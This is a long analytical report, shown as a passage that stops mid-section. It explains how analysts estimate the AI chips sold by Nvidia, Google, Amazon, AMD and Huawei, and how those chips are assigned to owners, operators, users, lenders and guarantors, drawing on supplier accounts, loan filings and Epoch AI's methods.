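# Estimating who holds AI compute from chip sales, cloud contracts and supplier financing records

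## What it means to hold AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centres house these chips by the thousand, and many of the chips are used by a company other than the one that bought them.

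No public register lists who has AI chips, so anyone who wants to know has to work it out from records that companies made for other purposes, such as suppliers' accounts, customs declarations, loan agreements and cloud contracts. The sums are large, with Nvidia alone reporting $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of all compute. But "control" is imprecise, because one company can own a chip while a second runs it and a third uses it, and a bank may be able to seize it from all of them.

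### From the designer to the developer

Suppose an AI developer runs a model on an Nvidia GPU that it rents. Several companies handled that chip first, and each left some record of it.

| Company in the chain | What it does | Record an outsider may find |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, such as Nvidia or AMD | Designs the chip and sells it | Revenue in its quarterly accounts |
| Contract manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC | Makes the chip to the designer's order | Its own revenue; the designer's purchase commitments |
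| Server maker | Mounts the chip with others in servers and racks | Its revenue; a customs entry if the goods cross a border |
| Owner | Buys the servers | Capital expenditure; an asset on the balance sheet; a loan filing if it borrowed |
| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and rents them out | A cloud contract, often visible only as an announcement or within a total |
| AI developer | Trains and runs models | Its spending on rented compute, if it publishes any |

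The third row causes much of the difficulty. Nvidia (2026) counts distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators among its direct customers, along with cloud companies and AI model makers, in its quarterly report for the period to July 2026. The buyer of record, which is the company named in the sale, may therefore never run a model. Five direct customers owed 70% of Nvidia's unpaid invoices at the end of that quarter, and the largest owed 22%. Nvidia doesn't name these customers in the note that gives the percentages, so the largest could be a cloud company that will keep its chips for years or an assembler that will pass them on within weeks.

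Customs entries can show what kind of goods crossed a border, their value and their declared destination, but that destination may be an assembly plant rather than the eventual owner's site. Balance sheets are better evidence of ownership but less detailed, because companies tend to report servers together with other equipment.

Some chips skip part of this route. Large cloud companies can buy directly from Nvidia. For TPUs, Epoch AI relies on the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google. Google can then be the designer, owner, operator and user of the same chip.

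Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe the industry as a network for this reason in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They ran automated searches over more than 13,000 public documents and extracted supply, investment and ownership links between about 9,700 organisations. Of the 50 links they tried to check by hand, 45 matched the source document on every field, one was wrong, and four could not be checked. The extraction looks sound on that small sample, but the data still has gaps and errors because companies keep many deals private and overstate others in press releases.

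### Owner, operator, user, lender, guarantor

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. In March 2026 one of its subsidiaries, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion. CoreWeave (2026) said in a filing with the US securities regulator that the loan was mainly to pay for GPU servers and other things needed to perform a customer contract. The filing names MUFG Bank as the loan's administrative agent and U.S. Bank as the collateral agent. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified the customer as Meta and reported that contracts with it worth at least $19 billion back the debt. So the subsidiary buys the chips, CoreWeave runs them, the lenders have a claim on them, and Meta, which owns many other chips, rents and uses them.

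The *owner* has title to the chips. It can sell them, move them, pledge them for a loan or choose whom to rent them to, as far as its existing contracts allow. An owner that has pledged its chips and rented them out for several years can decide little about them until the loan and the lease end. Estimates of ownership tend to use a looser definition than the legal one. In the main public attempt, *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), Epoch AI warns that it assigns chips without strict legal criteria and may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own through a separate legal entity. It counts rented chips under the cloud company, not the tenant.

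The *operator* runs the chips in a data centre and can switch them off or cut off a customer. It also knows which customer has which machines and how heavily they are used, which nobody further up the chain knows. The operator need not own the building, which often belongs to a landlord and is rented under a separate lease.

The *user* runs its work on the chips. It decides which model to train or serve, but a user that rents cannot sell the hardware or keep it when the contract ends. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google (Epoch AI, 2026). A lab that is part of a company that owns chips may still have use of only some of them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has no access to the large part of Google's compute that goes to cloud customers and other Google products. A company can also rent out capacity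 that it is itself renting, as Microsoft does when it supplies its customers with capacity from neoclouds.

How securely a user holds compute depends on the contract. Nvidia has signed agreements to take capacity from AI clouds that buy its products. These agreements let the cloud company stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone who pays more, so they don't prove that Nvidia is using the chips in any given month.

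The *lender* has no say in which model runs on an ordinary day, but if the borrower defaults, it can seize whatever the borrower pledged. An earlier CoreWeave loan, for $2.6 billion in July 2025, paid for equipment to serve OpenAI, according to CoreWeave (2025) and the lenders' law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025). Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* adds that the loan is secured by most of the assets of one subsidiary. If the lenders seized those assets, they would have servers in a data centre that they do not run, so they would need a buyer, or an operator willing to carry on. This is presumably why the 2026 loan is secured by the customer contract as well as the chips, since the customer's payments are worth having only while somebody keeps the machines on.

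The *guarantor* promises to pay if somebody else does not. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of the rent and power payments that an affiliate of OpenAI will owe on a data-centre site that SB Energy is developing in Ohio, up to $105 billion in total. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The guarantees take effect building by building, the first in the fiscal year ending in January 2029, and Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by the tenant. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) puts Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees at $118 billion and reports that Nvidia had paid nothing on them by November.

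Nvidia's guarantees for the Ohio site cover land, power and the building's shell. They don't give Nvidia ownership of any chips there or control over the site's operation. In return for the guarantees, however, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. A guarantor can therefore determine whose chips go into a data centre without having any right to use the data centre itself.

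### The state whose law reaches the chips

Governments also hold compute in a different sense, because they can give orders to the companies in all of these positions. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, set out two legal grounds for this. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its soil, including in data centres, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Norway, Norway has a claim under the territorial principle and the United States has one under the nationality principle. The customer's home state may also assert a claim.

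One study examined who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, to see how often claims to the same compute overlap. US companies operate 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects publish their chip counts. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects and 5% by value. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and projects worth 36% of the total have no identified operator, so either country's true share could be higher.

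Legal authority is also weaker than control. Whether a government can make an operator hand over data or shut out a customer depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and treaties. Still, a government can order a domestic company to act on chips already running abroad, whereas an export licence governs chips before they leave the country.

### Sold, delivered, installed, running

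Newer chips do far more work than older ones, so analysts add up capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak computing rate of one Nvidia H100 GPU. According to Epoch AI, each of Google's TPUv7 chips has about 2.3 times that rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

A total in H100e can still include chips at different stages. A chip is sold when a buyer commits to it and delivered when the buyer receives it. It is installed once it is in a data centre with power, cooling and network connections, and it is running only when it does work for a user.

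Suppliers' accounts record only delivery to the immediate customer. If Nvidia delivers a GPU to a server maker on 20 October, it can book the revenue in the quarter that ends five days later. The server maker may need until December to build the rack and ship it, and the cloud company may switch it on in January. Epoch AI bases its ownership figures mainly on suppliers' revenue. It does not correct for the server maker's part of this delay, and it says that installation can take further weeks or months.

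Payment dates do not help much in determining who holds compute, because a customer can pay before a chip is made or months after it starts running. In July 2026, Nvidia held $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers, while it gave some buyers with good credit ratings up to a year to pay.

The delay between revenue and operation has been getting shorter for some buyers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies, brought its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about one month, twice as fast as the previous generation. This is the supplier's own account of its best-equipped customers, and a neocloud waiting for a grid connection may take much longer. At Nvidia's rate of sales in that quarter, each month of delay means about $36 billion of equipment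 that has been counted as revenue but is not yet running.

### Who needs the answer

Export-control officials start with the buyer of record, because that is the company named on a licence application. They then need to know whether the chips stayed with the declared owner in the declared country. Increasingly, they also need to know who uses the chips, since a company barred from buying a chip may be able to rent one abroad. Ownership data omit such rentals. For example, Epoch AI's figure for China counts chips that Chinese companies bought, but not those they rent from cloud providers in other countries.

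Defence and intelligence analysts want to know how much compute a rival state could use in a crisis. For them, where the machines are and who operates them matter more than who owns them, because a government can give orders to whoever runs the machines on its territory. These analysts also have the worst records to work with. Richardson and colleagues note that some countries deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, especially supercomputers, and that their own data on China are limited.

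A competition regulator looks at owners, suppliers and the ties between them. Cen and colleagues argue that when a few companies hold the scarce inputs, they can set the terms of access and keep newcomers out. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) distinguishes Nvidia customers that can fall back on their own chips, such as Google and Microsoft, from those that need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment. A company in the second group may own its chips outright and still be in a poor position to buy from Nvidia's competitors. Regulators also look for circular financing, in which a supplier funds a company that then buys the supplier's products, because it can make demand look stronger than it is.

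Financial regulators care about lenders and guarantors, and about commitments that do not yet appear on balance sheets. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the rating agency Moody's that the largest technology companies had signed some $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not begun and were therefore not on their balance sheets. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* reports $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds on top of Nvidia's guarantees. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to honour these guarantees and commitments in the same year.

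Researchers who forecast AI development care most about who uses the compute, because the amount a developer can put into research and training is one of the better predictors of what its next models will be able to do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of compute by user for this purpose, separate from earlier estimates of sales and ownership. A forecaster leaves out GPUs that are not yet installed and counts a TPU that Google owns and rents to Anthropic as Anthropic's.

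## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold

AI chip suppliers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they shipped, so most counts come from dividing revenue by price per chip. The most comprehensive public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales and deliveries by chip model and quarter. It covers the US companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

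### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which was $131.4 billion for the nine months to October 2025. It then subtracts revenue from networking products, such as the cables and switches that connect chips, which Nvidia reports separately. This leaves $111.0 billion of "compute" revenue. Epoch AI also subtracts the 1% to 5% of compute revenue that comes from software and cloud services.

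The next step is to split what remains by chip model. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives reveal a good deal when they discuss results with investors. Based on their remarks, Blackwell, the generation that replaced the Hopper chips (H100 and H200), made up about a third of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter.

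The number of chips of one model is then:

*compute revenue × hardware's share × the model's share ÷ revenue per chip*

The last term, Nvidia's revenue per chip, is the hardest to estimate. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, and it sells some of them inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip than bare chips do. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a rack of B200s sells for $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Some of that money is networking revenue, which the calculation has already removed, and some goes to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per B200 and calls its widening of the range "somewhat unprincipled". Rebates and share warrants can lower what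 a large customer effectively pays.

### One quarter of Nvidia sales

Epoch AI's January 2026 data are detailed enough to retrace the calculation for July to September 2025. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so the estimates assume that Nvidia sold chips at a steady rate within each fiscal quarter.

| Chip | Spending | Price per chip | Chips (90% interval) | H100e per chip | H100e |
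|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3bn | $43,000 | 541,000 (461,000–638,000) | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8bn | $37,000 | 347,000 (298,000–404,000) | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2bn | $25,000 | 127,000 (104,000–155,000) | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 (made for China) | $0.2bn | $12,000 | 17,000 (14,000–20,000) | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5bn | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

For the B300, $23.3 billion divided by $43,000 gives 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the peak computing rate of an H100, so together they come to about 1.37 million H100e. (The spending column is itself a product of the estimated count and a rounded price, so the division is bound to come out. In the full model the revenue comes first.)

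If every price in the table is 10% too low, the same money bought only 938,000 chips, or 2.16 million H100e. If every price is 10% too high, it bought 1,147,000 chips, or 2.64 million H100e. The difference of 480,000 H100e is nearly as large as Huawei's total for all of 2025 in Epoch AI's methodology, which is 530,000. An error of 10% is quite possible, since the published range for the B300 runs from $38,000 to $49,000.

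An error in how sales are split between chip models can make the chip count too high and the estimate of computing capacity too low for the same quarter. Moving $1 billion from the B300 to the H100 adds about 17,000 chips to the count but takes about 19,000 H100e off total capacity, because the older H100 is cheaper but provides less computing per dollar.

Epoch AI accounts for these uncertainties with Monte Carlo sampling. A program randomly draws a price, a product split and a hardware share from the range allowed for each, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The published interval covers the middle 90% of the results. Across all suppliers, most intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, though Nvidia's are narrower.

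This kind of sampling covers only the uncertainties included in the model. Totals are also less certain than they might seem, because an error in the B300's price affects every quarter in which Nvidia sold B300s and does not cancel out when the quarters are added up.

Outsiders have had one good chance to test the method against Nvidia's own shipment figures. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the same period.

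The Hopper estimate is closer to Nvidia's figure than the Blackwell estimate is, but it is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted it in response to that figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a bug in its code had been using higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. The Blackwell estimate, which was about 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy without such adjustments.

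### Suppliers that publish less

Like Nvidia, AMD sells AI chips to outside customers, but it reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. An analyst therefore has to guess how much of AMD's data-centre revenue came from AI chips before dividing by price. That guess rests mainly on AMD's statement that these chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow AMD's AI chip revenue to between $1.7 billion and $2.4 billion.

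**Google** mostly uses its TPUs itself or rents them out, so its accounts don't list TPU sales, and the count starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, about 65% of it from custom processors. Google was by far the largest customer for these, so Epoch AI estimates that it spent around $12 billion on them.

TPUs have no market price to divide spending by, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate what a TPU costs to make, from the prices of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and add Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 50% of the price as gross profit, Google pays $10,000. At 65%, Google pays about $14,300, and a billion dollars buys 70,000 chips instead of 100,000. The central estimate for the TPU v7 is $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to that, but a third is $8,000.

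The mix of TPU generations matters even more than the margin. In January 2026, industry experts told Epoch AI that Google switches production to new generations faster than Epoch's model had assumed. After Epoch revised the model to reflect this and slightly lowered the margins, its estimate of TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5% and its estimate of spending by 3%.

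**Amazon** designs its Trainium chips in-house and rents them out, so for a long time the best evidence was the data centres that house them. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two campuses serving Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI then guessed what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. One version of this calculation gave a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI first published a figure of 2.5 million.

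In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate, which had been nearly 80% too high, to match. In a note in the January data, the researchers had written that they were "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. If the site estimates were right, the two campuses held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a larger share than the researchers had assumed in their model. The site estimates may also have been too high. It is also unclear whether "landed" means delivered or running.

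**Huawei** publishes nothing comparable about its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI combines other people's estimates of production. For 2024 these mostly agree on 400,000 to 450,000 of the 910B model, although the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2025 they are much further apart:

| Source | 910B | 910C (newer and faster) |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
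| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of all Ascend models | |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Epoch AI's researchers lean towards SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed and it specialises in semiconductors. They estimate 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow given how much the sources disagree. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100e, which is below the interval's lower bound. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to about 150,000 H100e even if every chip were a 910C. However, the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, and Huawei had also been using silicon from TSMC and imported memory. Even without the department's figure, the plausible range is wider than the published interval. The data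 also include a warning not to take Huawei's unit intervals too literally.

Cambricon, the other Chinese supplier, is small, but its sales are much easier to count because it publishes them in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI excludes about 7,000 small chips for other uses, which leaves about 110,000 data-centre chips, each equivalent to 0.26 H100e. The total is under 30,000 H100e, about a twentieth of the estimate for Huawei.

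Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which rest on reported revenue, wide press coverage and Nvidia's own shipment totals, and least confident in its Trainium figures. It does not rank the suppliers in between. Ranking Trainium last makes less sense now that Amazon has given a total for Trainium2. The methodology still leaves out Trainium3 for lack of evidence, but among chips already in the database, the count for Huawei looks like the weakest.

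### Checking the count against packaging and memory

A second test of the estimates is whether manufacturers could have made that many chips. Nearly every high-end AI chip needs two scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. HBM is stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the processor and the memory on a single base. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this test among the uses of a separate dataset on chip components.

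Epoch AI calculates the parts each model used from the number of chips. It divides the number of chips by the number of packages that fit on a wafer to get the number of packaging wafers, allowing for packages that fail. It multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte to get the value of the memory, with a similar allowance. The 541,000 B300s in the example quarter have 288 gigabytes each. At about $15 per gigabyte, they needed roughly $2.3 billion of memory, when the whole HBM market was worth $8 billion to $9.5 billion a quarter. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before a sale, so two-thirds of the parts count towards the previous quarter.

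On this basis, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. If either figure were well above 100%, something in the sales estimates would be wrong. If the estimate of the memory market is right, the four companies could have made at most about a tenth more chips before running out of memory. TSMC's output of advanced silicon isn't a useful check, because AI chips used only about 10% of it, so the chip count could be several times too high without exceeding the limit.

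Analysts at banks and research firms have also estimated how much packaging each company used, and Epoch AI's results are mostly close to theirs. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan 192,000. The largest disagreement is over Google's TPUs in the same year, where Epoch AI estimates 51,000 wafers and JP Morgan 70,000. However, JP Morgan's figure is for Broadcom and may include chips for other customers. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how independent the two estimates are.

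Component data limit estimates of total chip sales better than estimates of any one supplier's sales. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI later removed would have needed roughly $1.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), if each had about as much as an H100. That is 2.5% of the HBM sold in 2024 and 2025, far too little to show up in a comparison of chip estimates with memory sales.

Not every chip that is made gets sold. Nvidia wrote off H20 stock after the US government restricted the chip's export in April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates from the $1.9 billion charge that this stock amounted to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported another 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year. An estimate based only on memory and packaging supplies would have counted as sold about 1.3 million GPUs that Nvidia still held or had written off.

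### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released on 8 January 2026 according to the news site The Decoder, estimated that more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) had been sold. At full load, these chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. A later version of the methodology page gives a total of about 20 million H100e, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025. Part of the increase probably comes from sales at the end of 2025, because the January data for Nvidia and Google stopped in late October and early November. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate partly offset the increase, lowering the total by about 740,000 H100e.

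These totals omit chips from several smaller designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. They also count chips that owners have since retired, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

Estimates of the growth rate depend on the starting year. In January, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. An update of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, measures from 2024 and finds 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months, because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Over two years, the first rate multiplies sales by about 11 and the second by about 6. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, about 25 million H100e will have been added during the year, bringing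 the total to around 45 million by the end of it, though both figures are rough extrapolations rather than published counts.

The newest figure for a single supplier comes from Epoch AI, which reported on 4 November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs had doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and a shift to more powerful models accounts for the rest of the increase. The January data show 781,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 796,000 H100e. The computing power Broadcom shipped was therefore about two and a half times as high as a year earlier, but the number of chips had hardly changed, so a count of chips would miss nearly all of that growth.

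### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in both training and running models. The peak comes from the chip's specifications, not from measurement, and some Chinese chips lack the needed specification. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for the 910C, for example, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit figure.

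The main problem is that factors other than arithmetic speed often limit a chip. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and for each piece the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, an online essay, considers a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 H100s. Each step takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading, so chips serving one user at a time use about 0.2% of their peak arithmetic speed. Operators raise this share by processing many requests together, so that the chips read the parameters once for all of them, but memory and the links between chips can still limit speed.

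A total in H100e does not account for differences in memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and costs about $6,000 more, but the two also count the same. Chinese buyers paid around $12,000 for an H20, about half the price of an H100, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. This may mean the H20 is worth more than 0.15 H100e in practice, although export controls had left those buyers with few alternatives.

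The same omission may make custom chips look more capable than they are. According to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought nearly six times as much peak computing when spent on Google's TPU v6e as on Nvidia's H100s and H200s, and more than four times as much when spent on Amazon's Trainium2. Much of the difference must be Nvidia's profit margin, which Google and Amazon avoid by designing their own chips. Some of it may be memory and connections that Nvidia's customers pay for but that are left out of H100e.

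In the latest figures, peak arithmetic understates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. Measured with this index, capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. For years before that, the usual worry was that peak arithmetic exaggerated progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found in 2023 that computing performance had been doubling every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory speed had been doubling about every four.

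Those two rates imply that the average H100e could do about 77% more of this work than a year earlier, which is enough to reverse a ranking of companies. Suppose one company has 1.2 million H100e of chips typical of last year's stock, and another has 1 million H100e of chips typical of this year's. The first has 20% more H100e, but the second can run nearly 50% more agents.

The index is still calculated from chip specifications. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that measures how fast different chips serve models, including on long coding tasks. Measured speeds are better evidence of what a chip can do, but they vary with the model, text length, number of simultaneous users and software version. They therefore do not give a single conversion rate that an analyst could apply to 20 million H100e of chips in unknown use. Peak arithmetic performance remains the practical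 unit for a total across all suppliers, but it is a poor unit for comparing two companies that hold different chips and similar amounts of compute.

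## Assigning the chips to the companies that own them

Some of the chips in the sales count are easy to assign. Google appears to have owned all the TPUs delivered up to the end of 2025, and there are no reports of Amazon selling Trainium chips to anyone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Owners data therefore assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese buyers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia sells them to many companies and doesn't publish what each one bought.

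### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's published customer figures are easy to misread. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026 (the year to January 2026), separates direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself, from indirect customers, which get its products through a direct customer. Cloud companies appear in both definitions, so one can be a direct customer for some of its chips and an indirect customer for the rest.

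Two unnamed direct customers accounted for 22% (about $47.5 billion) and 14% of the year's revenue, according to the note. The larger one could be a server maker that passes on every chip it buys to other companies.

Nvidia also splits its revenue by where customers are headquartered. Customers based in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion, those in China and Hong Kong $19.7 billion, and those in all other countries outside the United States $4.3 billion. None of these groups is large enough to contain a $47.5 billion customer, so the company must be American. That seems to rule out Foxconn, the Taiwanese server manufacturer, and leaves either an American server maker such as Dell or a cloud company that orders directly. If it is Microsoft, Epoch AI's estimate of Microsoft's share is too low, because 22% of Nvidia's total revenue would be about 24.5% of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI gives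 Microsoft 21%.

The location of a customer's headquarters is weak evidence of where the chips end up. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, so even Nvidia doesn't have an exact record of who gets its chips.

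Newer filings are no more specific, because Nvidia does not name the direct customers whose shares of sales it reports. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) covers the quarter to July 2026, and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of sales in the quarter to October.

### Which companies the labels cover

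Nvidia's statements about groups of customers are more useful, because they appear to describe the companies that end up with the chips. Epoch AI assumes that these statements include indirect purchases, because so much hardware passes through server makers that the big cloud companies could hardly account for half of Nvidia's revenue through direct orders alone.

Nvidia keeps changing the customer groups it reports. Through most of 2025 it gave a figure for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. That group excluded Meta, which was not a cloud company. For the quarter to January 2026 Nvidia switched to "hyperscalers". Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said these were its top five cloud providers and hyperscalers, a group that must include Meta.

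In May 2026 Nvidia replaced both labels with two categories that together cover all its data-centre revenue. Nvidia defines Hyperscale as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) as everything else. Gizmodo read the change as an attempt to show investors that Nvidia depends less on a few giant companies, while Jensen Huang said the business had grown so large that splitting it made it easier to understand.

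Three months later, Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated the figures for the earlier quarters. Readers can compare both the original and restated figures with what Nvidia said at the time.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time (share of data-centre revenue) | Hyperscale share before the company moved | Hyperscale share after it moved |
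|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | None | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | Top five, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | Replaced by the new split | 50% | 57% |
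| July 2026 | | | 55% |
| October 2026 | | | 56% |

ACIE accounted for $40.3 billion of $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026. In the next quarter, it accounted for $47.5 billion of $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

The April 2025 row does not fit Epoch AI's reading of the labels. Hyperscale should include Meta and all the large cloud providers, but it is only 45% in the earlier version, and Nvidia had said that the cloud providers alone were just under 50%. Perhaps Nvidia was already counting the company it later moved, or some smaller clouds, as large cloud providers. The match is better for fiscal 2026 as a whole. The earlier version puts Hyperscale at 54.5% of data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI, which wrote its methodology before either version came out, had estimated just over 55% for its five companies. This does not prove that Epoch AI's reading is right, because Nvidia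 has not listed the members of Hyperscale, and "consumer internet companies" could include Chinese ones.

Nvidia also revealed how much one customer had bought when it restated its figures. The data-centre totals are the same in both versions, so the difference in their breakdown is that company's purchases: about $6.1 billion in fiscal 2025, $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia hasn't named the company. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026) reports that the investor Gene Munster believes it is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, and the restatement implies more than 6%, so he is wrong about either the company or the amount.

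If he is right about the company, the ownership data may have a gap. The restatement implies purchases worth nearly 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over two years, while Epoch AI attributes around 3% of the Nvidia chips sold since 2022 to xAI. Epoch AI bases that figure mainly on the capacity running in xAI's data centres, so chips that were delivered but not yet installed would account for some of the difference.

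### Shares for each company

Nvidia's disclosures limit how much the large companies could have bought in total, but they don't show how much each company bought. To estimate that, Epoch AI starts with outside analysts' published estimates, most of which date from 2024.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. To compare the two estimates, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

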